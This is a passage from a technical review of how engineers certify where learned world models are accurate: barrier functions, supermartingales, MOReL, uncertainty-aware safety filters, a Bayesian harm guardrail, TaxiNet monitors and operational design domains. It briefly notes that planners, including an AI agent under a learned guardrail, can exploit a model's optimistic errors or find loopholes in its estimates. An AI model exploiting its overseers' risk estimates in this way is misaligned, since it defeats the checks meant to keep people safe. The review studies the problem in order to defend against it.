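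Requiring only that B not be rising on the boundary, where B = 0, is not enough. Suppose a robot moves right at speed 1 and the certificate is B(x) = x³. B changes at a rate of 3x², which is 0 at the boundary x = 0, so B is not rising there. But the robot still passes through x = 0, and B becomes positive.

Discrete-time proofs cover only the moments at which steps end. A fast robot could leave V and return between those moments, or hit a thin obstacle. Engineers therefore also need a limit on how far the robot can move within a step.

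### Error limits that hold only with some probability

The 92.7% in the 2020 paper is the probability that the estimated constants are large enough. If they are, every plan in D is safe, however long it runs. Otherwise, all robots using the same model could be at risk at the same time.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, extended this kind of guarantee to noisy robots. With noise, the slopes the earlier method relies on have no upper limit, because two measurements at almost the same point can differ noticeably. They therefore trained a second network to predict the largest possible deviation at each point, and used extreme value theory to estimate how much too low its predictions could be. They assume the noise is bounded. They tested the method in simulation and on two real robots, a small quadrotor and a wheeled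 vehicle.

Other methods give a separate probability of error for each step, and these probabilities add up. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, point out that trusted domains need dense data, and let the robot temporarily leave the region the data covers. They use conformal prediction, which tests a model on data not used in training to set an error limit that new errors should rarely exceed. Their version gives more weight to data near the robot's planned state. If the probability of exceeding the limit is 0.1% per step, the risk that at least one error exceeds its limit is up to 2% after 20 steps. After 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

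The risk also includes a term for how much the errors in a new place differ from those in the data. This term is generally unknown, because nobody has measured the errors there. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that errors change smoothly, so that nearby measurements are a good guide. Their approach made a simulated car and quadcopter safer than methods with a fixed error limit did, especially in places the data didn't cover.

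*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) specifies two numbers, a probability of safety and a confidence level. If these are 99% and 95%, up to 1% of a plan's runs may fail because of random disturbances. There is also up to a 5% chance that the sampled data were misleading, in which case the failure rate could be much higher. A certificate should state both the probability of safety and the confidence level.

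### Supermartingales

Sometimes V contains no invariant set because a rare disturbance can push the system out. A supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises, can then be used to prove an upper bound on the probability that the system leaves V.

Suppose a robot is climbing a slippery ramp to a charging dock. In each step it gets 1 metre closer with probability 0.8 and otherwise slides back 1 metre. It starts 2 metres from the dock, and its model is accurate only at distances below 5 metres. Let B be 3 to the power of (distance − 2):

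| Distance from the dock | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m (exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Expected B after the next step | – | 0.29 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 7.8 | – |

B starts at 1 and falls on average in every step. If more than 1 in 27 runs reached the exit, where B is 27, the average of B over all runs would be above 1, which is impossible. The probability of an exit is therefore at most 1/27, or 3.7%. The exact probability is about 1.5%. A checker only has to confirm a few values of B and the four expected values in the bottom row, all for steps that start in V.

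A small region weakens this proof too. If the model is accurate only below 3 metres, B equals 3 at the exit, and the certificate bounds the probability of exit at 33%. The exact probability is 24%, so no other choice of B could bring the bound below 24%.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a version called a reach-avoid supermartingale, in which B must fall on average by at least a fixed amount until the system reaches its target or B gets as high as it is in the unsafe states. This also proves that one of the two eventually happens, so the robot on the ramp reaches its dock with probability at least 96.3%. For safety alone, B only has to not rise on average, and it is then called a stochastic barrier function. If B uses powers of 4 instead of 3, its expected value stays constant, and the limit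 on the exit probability falls to 1/64, or 1.6%.

Žikelić and colleagues train one neural network as the controller and another as B. A verifier checks the conditions and returns any counterexamples for further training. It tests the expected fall in B only on a grid of states, and requires a larger fall at those states to cover the ones in between. In three simulated tasks, the method certified success probabilities between 90.4% and 93.3%. For controllers with little training, it found no certificate in any of the three tasks when the controller was fixed, but succeeded in two when it could also adjust the controller.

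Ammann lists barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates for ARIA's programme. But checking a neural network on a grid can take a lot of computation. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs a trillion.

The verifier also treats the world model as exact and assumes that no step leads out of a bounded state space. To prove that a robot stays in V, engineers would have to choose a larger state space and label everything outside V as unsafe. They would also have to account for model error when calculating expected values.

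*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) combines certificates for the separate stages of a longer task. The stages' probabilities multiply, so five stages guaranteed at 95% each give only 77% for the whole task. The paper therefore also proves that a reach-avoid supermartingale guarantees a higher probability of success than the 2022 paper showed.

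### Enlarging the region with new data

If V is too small to contain an invariant, the robot may have to collect more data, and it must do so safely. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the robot chooses movements that are safe under every model still consistent with its data and that end in a known safe set. Along the way, it takes measurements where the models disagree most. The induction requires only that one of these models is correct.

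*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how such a region grew with more data in a simulated task where a cart balances a pole. The learning algorithm uses its model only inside this region, called the "sufficiently certain set". In each of the first five rounds of training, the model's single-step prediction error was below 0.01 at every tested point in the set. The model was accurate in a considerably larger region, so the set was a cautious estimate. But the tests covered only selected points, so they don't rule out larger errors between them.

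## Learned world models that treat unfamiliar states as failures

A trusted domain is practical for a robot with a dozen measured variables, because a program can list the training points and measure distances to them. But even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and nobody knows which distances between images matter for a model's accuracy. For robots that rely on cameras, researchers therefore use a detector, a program that estimates where the learned world model is accurate. The planner must treat everything outside that estimated region as a failure.

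### A HALT state for everything unknown

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings, without trying actions itself. Its detector labels every state-action pair as "known" or "unknown". A pair is known only if the learned model's probability for any set of next states is guaranteed to be within α of the true probability. The known pairs therefore form V, and α is the claimed limit on the model's error inside V.

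The planner uses a pessimistic version of the learned model. Known state-action pairs behave as the learned model predicts, but every unknown pair leads to HALT, an absorbing state with a low reward at every step. If that reward is the lowest possible, −R, no real outcome of an unknown pair can be worse than HALT.

The main theorem concerns a policy's value J, which is its expected total reward. A reward k steps ahead counts only γᵏ as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly below 1. For every policy,

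J(real world) ≥ J(pessimistic model) − 2R·D₀/(1 − γ) − 2γR·α/(1 − γ)²

D₀ is the distance between the real and learned distributions of starting states. The error terms can be large. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, J always lies between −100 and 100. An α of 0.001 lowers the guaranteed value by 19.8, and an α of 0.01 lowers it by 198, which leaves almost no guarantee.

By the same reasoning, the real probability of harm or exit over n steps exceeds the modelled one by at most nα. For the ten-step system, an α of 0.001 would raise the bound from 10.5% to 11.5%.

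The theorem assumes a detector that labels a pair as known only when the model's accuracy on it is guaranteed, but doesn't show how to build such a detector. For their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights. They counted a pair as known if the networks' predictions differed by less than a hand-tuned threshold. Agreement between networks doesn't guarantee accuracy, so this version has no α and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

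MOReL still had the best average result in 12 of 20 tests, which covered four simulated walking and running robots with five sets of recordings each. The next best algorithm led in 5. The learned policy's value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its real value. The results depended heavily on the recordings. A four-legged robot scored about 3,660 with recordings from a partly trained policy but only 1,000 with recordings of random movements. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that learns only from recordings can do much better than MOReL.

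Later work modified this construction. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant of MOReL in which the known set is easier to construct. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sends unfamiliar pairs to an absorbing state, but with a reward of 0. This choice needs care because, if a robot loses a point for every minute it works, the absorbing state is better than working and the planner will steer towards it.

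### Planners that find the model's mistakes

Kidambi and colleagues also ran their planner without the detector. It did well at first, but for three of the four robots its real performance fell after a few hundred rounds of improvement. They attribute this to model exploitation, in which a planner that searches a model for good outcomes tends to find the places where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

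This happens even if the model has no overall bias. Suppose 1,000 plans are each really worth 10 points, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prediction for a randomly chosen plan is right on average. But the planner chooses the plan with the highest prediction, and that prediction will typically be about 13.2 points.

The probability of leaving V therefore depends on how the planner chooses its plans. If the model wrongly predicts a quick and safe route for one plan in 1,000, a test on random plans would find an error rate of 0.1%, but a planner that looks for the quickest route might choose the faulty plan every time. An error rate measured while people or an older controller operated a system may be a poor estimate of how often a new planner will run into errors. For the same reason, the 208 days of observation would support the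 tank model's accuracy only for the way the valve was operated during those days.

Researchers still treat this as an open problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and list, among the basic difficulties, that optimization can favour overly optimistic predictions. They also note that a physics simulator may come with explicit validity assumptions, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalizes. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain none of the forklifts that drive there. The robot would take the shortcut unless a verifier marked the route as uncertified.

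HALT makes such shortcuts less attractive but doesn't rule them out. A plan with a 1% chance of reaching HALT can still have the highest expected reward if its reward in the other 99% of cases is high enough.

### Safe predictions for states the model has never seen

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) add unfamiliar states to the failures that a robot must avoid, whatever the reward. Their world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state for each action. A classifier trained on labelled recordings estimates from the latent state whether a failure has occurred.

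In one example, a simulated car must avoid a rectangle that it never entered in the training data. When Seo and colleagues had the model predict a drive into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it. The model had learned only what safe driving looks like, so it produced a familiar picture. A safety check based on these predictions would classify the drive as safe. Checking for unfamiliar predicted states wouldn't catch the error either, because the model predicts a familiar one.

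The detector therefore has to judge the current latent state and the action together. Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. They measure uncertainty as the entropy (spread) of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the result is 0, because they agree that the outcome is noisy. If five equally confident networks predict five clearly different outcomes, the result is ln 5, or about 1.6.

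A threshold ε then separates familiar steps from unfamiliar ones. For a task with simulated blocks, the researchers set aside 100 recorded runs and found the uncertainty level that 95% of each run's steps stayed below. They set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. By conformal prediction, there is at least a 95% chance that a new run from the same source will have at least 95% of its steps below ε.

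This guarantee limits only false alarms. It would hold even if the threshold were so high that the detector never raised an alarm. Limiting missed alarms in the same way would require examples of unfamiliar states, which by definition the researchers don't have.

The threshold enters the safety calculation through a margin, which is negative if something is wrong:

m(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

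Here z is the latent state, ℓ(z) is negative if the classifier reports a failure, u is the uncertainty of the step that led to z, and κ is a positive constant. A safety value extends this to the future:

W(z, u) = min{ m(z, u), the highest W that any action can lead to }

If W is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail or leave the familiar region whatever it does. Before each action, a filter predicts the next state and, if W is too low at that state, replaces the action with one from a fallback policy. The states with W ≥ 0 would form an invariant inside V if W were computed exactly and the model were correct. But Seo and colleagues approximate W by reinforcement learning inside the learned model, so the resulting W proves nothing about the robot.

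### How often the filter worked

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car whose exact dynamics are known, so they could compare its classifications with the truth. The training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures. The filter identified 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when the threshold was 0.3 higher, so its performance depends heavily on calibration. A detector that evaluated only the predicted state, and not the action, identified 56%.

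Unfamiliar states can also be harmless. In a test with an obstacle in the middle of the picture, the car could safely drive out of view, where the model had hardly any data. To make the filter allow this, the researchers used the car's true position to exempt those states, which a real robot often couldn't do.

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The training data came from 3,000 runs, some of them failures, and the table shows results for 1,000 random starting positions.

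| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Model trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, but noise also counts as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating unfamiliar steps as failures reduced the arm's failures by a third compared with filtering only known failures, but the arm still failed in one run out of five. The variant that also counts noise as uncertainty had the lowest failure rate, but it often prevented the arm from doing anything useful.

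The researchers also tried the filter on a real robot arm that played Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. They had 720 recorded runs, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 movement sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with the new filter than with the one for known failures. An extended version stops the robot and calls for a person if even the fallback action is too uncertain. Changing a block's colour didn't trigger this stop, but larger changes to the picture did.

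Seo and colleagues state that their filter doesn't guarantee safety and that the model can be wrong about familiar steps too. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar state and that no unknown disturbances occur.

### Networks that agree on a wrong answer

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains one way such detectors fail. Recordings without collisions contain little variety in steering near obstacles, because the driver had to steer away each time. A model trained on them learns that the car turns away near an obstacle, but not how much this depends on the steering. It then predicts nearly the same outcome for any steering command, and the detector accepts that outcome because it resembles the recordings.

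They turn this into a theorem. Let d be the difference between a new command and a recorded one. Suppose the real outcome changes by at least d, but the predicted outcome changes by at most 0.2d. If the prediction for the recorded command is off by 0.02, the error for the new command is at least 0.8d − 0.02, which exceeds 0.3 once d is above 0.4. If the detector's score changes no faster than the prediction, the score rises by at most 0.2d. If the recorded command scored 0.1 below the alarm threshold, the detector therefore accepts every command up to d = 0.5. Commands with d between 0.4 and 0.5 have errors above 0.3 but raise no alarm.

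Several networks trained on the same recordings can share the same mistake, so their disagreement doesn't necessarily reveal it. In tests with a simulated car, disagreement sometimes fell as the steering moved further from the recorded commands. A planner that avoids disagreement could then favour commands whose effects the networks predict wrongly. Yu and colleagues change the training so that the model responds more strongly to commands where it has plenty of data. This improved detection in simulation and on a real robot, but they note that it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

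### A bound over all theories the data have not ruled out

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach that needs no detector. It applies Bayesian induction to a list of theories about the world. Before an action, a guardrail estimates how likely harm is under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail sorts them from most to least probable. A theory stays in the set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. (This α is a cut-off, unrelated to the α in MOReL.) The main bound is as follows. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

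true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

The proof uses a supermartingale, like the one for the robot on the slippery ramp. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability never rises on average, so the chance that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory always keeps at least δ times its prior probability. That is enough to keep it in the set, so the maximum over the set is at least as high as the true value.

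For the tank, suppose three theories about the day's water supply remain:

| Theory | Probability | Chance of overflow if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure stays below 4 bar | 95% | 0.1% |
| The pressure sometimes doubles | 4.9% | 30% |
| Someone adds water with a hose | 0.1% | 90% |

The weighted average is about 1.7%, but it isn't a bound, because the true theory may be one of the less probable ones. If the true theory's prior was at least 1% and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.0005. With α = 0.0004, all three theories stay in the set and the bound is 90%. The hose theory would leave the set only if data pushed its probability below about 0.04%.

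The bound holds for every action at once, so a planner can't get around it by searching for an action whose risk is underestimated. It also applies to data that arrive in sequence and depend on earlier actions. A simpler version for independent data uses only the theory with the highest product of its probability and its predicted chance of harm. That version holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give a threshold.

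The bound requires the true theory to be on the list. If nobody had thought of the hose, the other two theories would share all the probability, and the bound would be at most 30% even on a day when the neighbour waters the garden. The Bayesian approach replaces the assumption that the system stays in V with the assumption that one of the listed theories is right. A longer list makes the second assumption more plausible, but it usually leaves less prior probability for each theory, so the guardrail has to be more cautious.

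Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small game where too high a reward causes an explosion. The game had ten options, 1,024 equally likely theories and up to 25 moves. For δ = 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005. Explosions were rare with α close to 0, but the guardrail rejected almost every move, while with α close to 1 it rejected few moves and explosions were frequent. Even with exact risk estimates, allowing a 10% chance of an explosion on each move can lead to about a 93% chance of one over 25 moves.

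Exact Bayesian induction is impractical for realistic systems, so Bengio and colleagues want to train neural networks to estimate the probabilities. But an AI agent might then find loopholes in the estimates, which would bring back model exploitation. The researchers list this as an open problem, along with excessive caution and the search for the most pessimistic plausible theory.

### What a checker can confirm

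Of these methods, only the Bayesian bound and MOReL's theorem yield a result that a checker can verify, and both rest on assumptions that the checker must accept as axioms. For the game with 1,024 theories, a checker could recalculate every probability and the maximum, but it would have to accept that the true theory is on the list. For MOReL, it could confirm a policy's value in a small pessimistic model and subtract the error terms, but it would have to accept α.

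The detectors that researchers ran in experiments have measured detection rates, such as the 95% of unsafe states recognized in the car task. "The networks disagree by at most ε" is still a precise formula for V that a program can evaluate, and a verifier could in principle prove that the learned model never leaves that region. But a validity statement also needs a claim about the model's accuracy inside V, and the detector doesn't provide one.

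Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, calls disagreement between networks "a diagnostic, not a certificate". He proposes that a model for critical equipment should, for every action, either predict the consequence within a certified tolerance or report that it can't. Engineers have come close to this with reduced-order models, which simplify a system's physics to a few variables. In the early 2010s, such a model controlled cooling in a research data centre, with an error bound calculated before each prediction was used. But Ghosh notes that such bounds covered only seconds and relied on constants that had to be measured again for each building.

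Some recent papers compute certificates for learned models. *Certified World Models* (2026) estimates from the network alone how far ahead its predictions remain useful, based on how fast small errors grow. In tests on 15 publicly available models of simulated robots, the estimates were too optimistic for some tasks because the models' own bias grew faster than those small errors. *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model keeps its internal version of energy constant while the true energy drifts. Its certificates therefore use the energy computed from physical positions and momenta, which are decoded from the latent state.

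According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), researchers have also found conditions under which a barrier function learned in a latent space is valid for the real system. These conditions again require the model to be accurate. Roughly, its prediction from an encoded state must be close to the encoding of the real next state.

Delgrange proposes that a certificate should state whether the specification is met and how closely the model matches the environment, and that the agent should update the certificate as it collects data. In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a new world model as a short program in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models that existing verifiers can check. People could read the program and add a condition such as "no forklifts in the shortcut", which they can't do with a neural network's weights. The proposal is a research agenda and has no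 experimental results so far.

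## Aircraft taxiing by camera and conditions that cannot be measured directly

Some validity statements contain conditions that no program can evaluate during operation, because the system cannot measure the quantities in them. TaxiNet, a neural network for steering aircraft on the ground, is a well-studied example. It uses a camera image of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and that line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line.

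An obvious condition for V would be "the estimated distance is off by at most 1 metre". Engineers can test this in advance on images for which they know the true distance. While the aircraft is taxiing, however, a monitor has only the estimate, so it can't calculate the error. An aircraft with an instrument that reliably measured the true distance wouldn't need TaxiNet. ModelPlex's monitors for noisy sensors don't help, because they assume a known maximum error.

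### A condition on the network's outputs

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) place a condition on the network's outputs, which a monitor can read, instead of on the error. They calculate which sequences of outputs keep the aircraft safe.

The model consists of the camera, the network, the controller and the aircraft's motion. The industry partner supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction. The simplest version divides the taxiway into left, centre and right bands, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line. It divides the heading into left, straight ahead and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. After each image, the controller turns left, turns right or goes straight.

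Let M be the controller and the motion together, P the two safety properties, and N any combination of camera and network. The weakest assumption A is the condition for which

M ∥ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A,

where ∥ means that the two parts run together. Any network that satisfies A is safe, and any network that violates it can cause a violation of P.

To find A, the algorithm first lets the estimates take any value and marks every violation of P as an error. It then works backwards and marks the states from which no estimate could prevent an error. Finally, it removes everything the monitor can't observe. It treats a sequence of outputs as an error if that sequence could lead to either a safe state or an error, and A is what remains.

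For the three-band model, the version of A that uses only the network's outputs has seven states. Each corresponds to one position and heading of the aircraft:

| Aircraft's position and heading | Safe steering |
|---|---|
| Centre, straight ahead | Any |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight or right |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight or left |
| Left, straight ahead | Straight or right |
| Left, pointing left | Right only |
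| Right, straight ahead | Straight or left |
| Right, pointing right | Left only |

The monitor stops the aircraft if an estimate would make the controller steer in any other way. It doesn't need to measure the position because, in the model, the aircraft starts in the centre pointing straight ahead and each command has exactly one result, so the past commands determine where the aircraft is.

The proof no longer needs an assumption about the camera or the network, but it does assume that the real aircraft starts and moves exactly as modelled. If wind could leave the nose pointing left, right or straight ahead after any command, then by the third command no steering would be safe for every position the aircraft might be in, and the monitor would have to reject every output. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that in some systems no condition on the outputs alone can ensure safety.

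A second version of A also refers to the aircraft's true position, so it can't run as a monitor, but engineers can use it to test and train the network. This version also shows that a bound on the estimate's error would be a poor condition. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, any estimate that leads to a left turn is acceptable. When the aircraft is 7.8 metres to the right at 20 degrees, an estimate of 2.5 metres to the left at 20 degrees is harmless, although it is off by more than 10 metres. When the aircraft is 2.8 metres to the right at 12 degrees, a much closer estimate of 2.6 metres and 11.5 degrees makes the controller go straight, and in the model the aircraft then leaves the taxiway. The model is too coarse here, since a real aircraft at 2.8 metres is still more than 5 metres from the edge. With 101 bands instead of three, A has 301 states, and the calculation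 took 82 seconds on a laptop.

### How often the monitor would stop the aircraft

A monitor that stops the aircraft on every trip would be safe but useless. To estimate how often it would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it chose the correct band and heading:

| True position or heading | Correct estimate |
|---|---|
| Left band | 31.9% |
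| Centre band | 96.2% |
| Right band | 60.2% |
| Pointing left | 95.7% |
| Straight ahead | 67.5% |
| Pointing right | 51.6% |

They wrote a PRISM model with these probabilities and verified that the modelled aircraft with the monitor never violates either safety property. They also found that the probability of a stop tends to 1 as the trip gets longer. A more accurate version of the network delays this but does not prevent it.

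A hand calculation from the published probabilities gives the monitor in the three-band model about an 8% chance of stopping the aircraft within two images and about a 49% chance within ten. None of these stops is a false alarm within the model, because the monitor intervenes only if the next command would violate a safety property. The coarse bands exaggerate the problem, but the network also seems far from good enough to steer alone.

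This calculation treats the errors in successive images as independent, but an aircraft that taxis at night has poor images for the whole trip. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so a single table of probabilities may not be accurate for either. Brightness, unlike the network's error, is easy to measure, so engineers could include it in V.

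Another approach is to model the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how Katz and colleagues did this for taxiing in 2022. They trained an image generator on pictures from a flight simulator, with two extra inputs for the variation between images taken from the same position. They then replaced the generator with a smaller network, divided the possible starting states into 128 × 128 cells, and verified the resulting system with standard tools. Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce, so V must include the condition that the real camera never produces any others.

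The 2026 paper tests its image model by comparing the network's estimates from generated images with those from real test images. For each true position, it plots the median estimate and the middle half of the estimates. This is a sensible test of typical images, but the plots omit the most extreme estimates, which matter most for safety. The researchers ran their verification procedure only on their other example, emergency braking.

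### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A monitor may be able to estimate the probability that an assumption holds even when nobody can measure this directly. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify a system under explicit assumptions, give each assumption a monitor that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and combine the confidences into one number. How they combine them depends on the logic of the proof. If the proof needs two assumptions to hold, the number estimates the probability that both do. If the system needs only one of two redundant sensors, the number estimates the probability that at least one works.

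Such a warning is useful only if violated assumptions usually lead to harm. Ruchkin and colleagues express this with two numbers:

- **e₁** is an upper limit on the probability that a real run is safe, given that the model could not have produced it.
- **e₂** is an upper limit on the probability that a run is safe, given that the model could have produced it but it violates the assumptions.

Their theorem is that

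P(safe | the run is outside the verified model) ≤ e₁ + e₂,

where the verified model is the model restricted by the assumptions. Every run outside it belongs to exactly one of the two groups. The probability on the left is therefore a weighted average of the two groups' probabilities, so the larger of e₁ and e₂ would also be a valid limit.

This is an upper limit on safety, which is unusual in this field. It shows that an alarm is informative but doesn't show that the system is protected. It also conflicts with the habit of building in a margin. The tank's V ends at 4 bar, but at 4.5 bar the inflow would be only about 0.106 metres a minute, and the tank would still not overflow. If most violations are this mild, e₂ is close to 1 and the theorem provides almost no information.

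A second theorem shows that if the combined confidence overstates the true probability that the assumptions hold by at most some amount, it overstates the true probability of safety by at most that amount. This follows from the safety proof, because every run that satisfies the assumptions is safe. But the size of the overstatement has to be estimated from recorded data.

### Rules for combining the numbers

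The simplest way to combine confidences in two necessary assumptions is to multiply them. Suppose an underwater vehicle's monitors report 0.95 for "the vehicle is in a position from which the proof works" but, because a fin is stuck, only 0.10 for "it moves as the model predicts". The product is 0.095. An equally weighted average would be 0.525, which is far too high if both assumptions are necessary.

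Even the product can be too optimistic. If each monitor's confidence can be off by up to 0.05, a product of 0.90 guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. This guarantee also requires the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues found this approximately true in their tests, but it can fail if violations share a cause, such as muddy water that could affect both the vehicle's sensors and its fins.

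The tests of the rules used two simulated systems with neural network controllers. In the first, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. It may fail if the hill is steeper than the model assumes, or if its starting position and sensor errors are unfavourable. In the second, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, and in a third of the runs a fin may get stuck. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

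When the assumptions were violated, the car still succeeded in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%, so violations were a good predictor of failure. The table compares the reported confidence with how often the system was actually safe. The overstatement is the most that confidence exceeded actual safety in any of ten confidence ranges, and a negative value means the monitor was too cautious in every range.

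| Monitor | Car: average error | Car: largest overstatement | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Model consistency only | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The product did better than either monitor alone, but an overstatement of 0.18 is large for a safety argument. Logistic regression did somewhat better than the product, but it needs recordings in which both monitors ran at the same time.

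Ruchkin and colleagues also calibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product then understated safety in every range, but its average error rose from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the largest overstatement hardly changed, because one monitor became more overconfident when its confidence was 90% or more. They suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than as the final decision on safety, which seems right given these numbers.

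### Regions defined by sensor readings

Engineers can also define the region in terms of readings from the available sensors. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes methods for safety-critical systems that rely on machine learning, from modelling to assurance during operation. In 2022, Torfah, Sanjit Seshia and others proposed a way to learn an operational design domain that a monitor can check.

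*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates their definition. The engineers choose which readings the monitor may use and how many steps d it should look ahead. A sequence of readings belongs to the domain if every run of the system that could have produced it stays safe for the next d steps. A monitor is a program that takes the last few readings and returns 1 if they are inside the domain and 0 if they are outside it.

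The words "every run that could have produced it" make the domain depend on the sensors. Suppose a car travelling at 28 metres per second is 80 metres from an obstacle. With the brakes from the earlier example, it needs 56 metres to stop on a dry road and 131 on a wet one. Without a wetness sensor, the car gets the same readings on both roads, so the domain excludes both situations and the car has to slow down even when the road is dry. Adding a wetness sensor would enlarge the domain to include the dry road, even with the same brakes.

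This domain describes where the system is safe, whereas V describes where the model is accurate. The same construction works for V if the specification is "the system stays in V". The monitor then predicts exits from V, which gives a backup controller time to act.

Nobody can calculate the domain exactly for a complex system, so the 2022 method learns a monitor from simulated runs, looks for runs in which the monitor is wrong, and retrains it with them. The monitor can miss an alarm, giving no warning when a violation follows d steps later, or raise a false alarm when no violation would have followed. Missed alarms are usually worse, so training should favour false alarms over missed ones.

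In a bachelor's thesis, Cluitmans tested a variant of this method on a simulated car that must avoid a parked one. The monitors were decision trees, which classify readings through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the car braked at every alarm. In the simplest scenario, few runs ended in a collision and the number of alarms was stable. In more complex ones, the monitors became oversensitive and raised far more alarms than there were collisions. These numbers don't give the false-alarm rate directly, because once the car has braked, it is impossible to tell whether it would have crashed.

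*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, applies operational design domains to AI agents based on language models and also includes institutional rules in the domain. A robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, for example, but not be allowed to at certain hours. Leaving the domain invalidates all guarantees that depend on it and triggers a fallback. A monitor estimates the state of the world, and a fixed rule decides whether that estimate lies in the domain. Identical estimates always get the same verdict, which makes decisions easier to audit. But a wrong estimate will produce the same wrong verdict every time, so the TaxiNet problem remains.

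### The cost of missed and false alarms

Every monitor that reports a confidence needs a threshold for the alarm, and a stricter threshold exchanges missed alarms for false ones. Let q be the share of trips in which the system leaves V, m the share of those exits that the monitor misses, and f the share of the other trips in which it raises a false alarm. Then

unnoticed exits per trip = q × m

needless stops per trip = (1 − q) × f

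Suppose an airport has 100,000 taxiing trips a year, and the aircraft leaves V in one trip out of 1,000, perhaps because of fog. The table shows three invented settings for the monitor:

| Missed alarms (m) | False alarms (f) | Unnoticed exits a year | Needless stops a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |
| 5% | 1% | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 44% |

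Because exits are rare, most alarms are false in all three cases. At the strictest setting, pilots would see about 100 false alarms for every real one and might well start to ignore the alarms.

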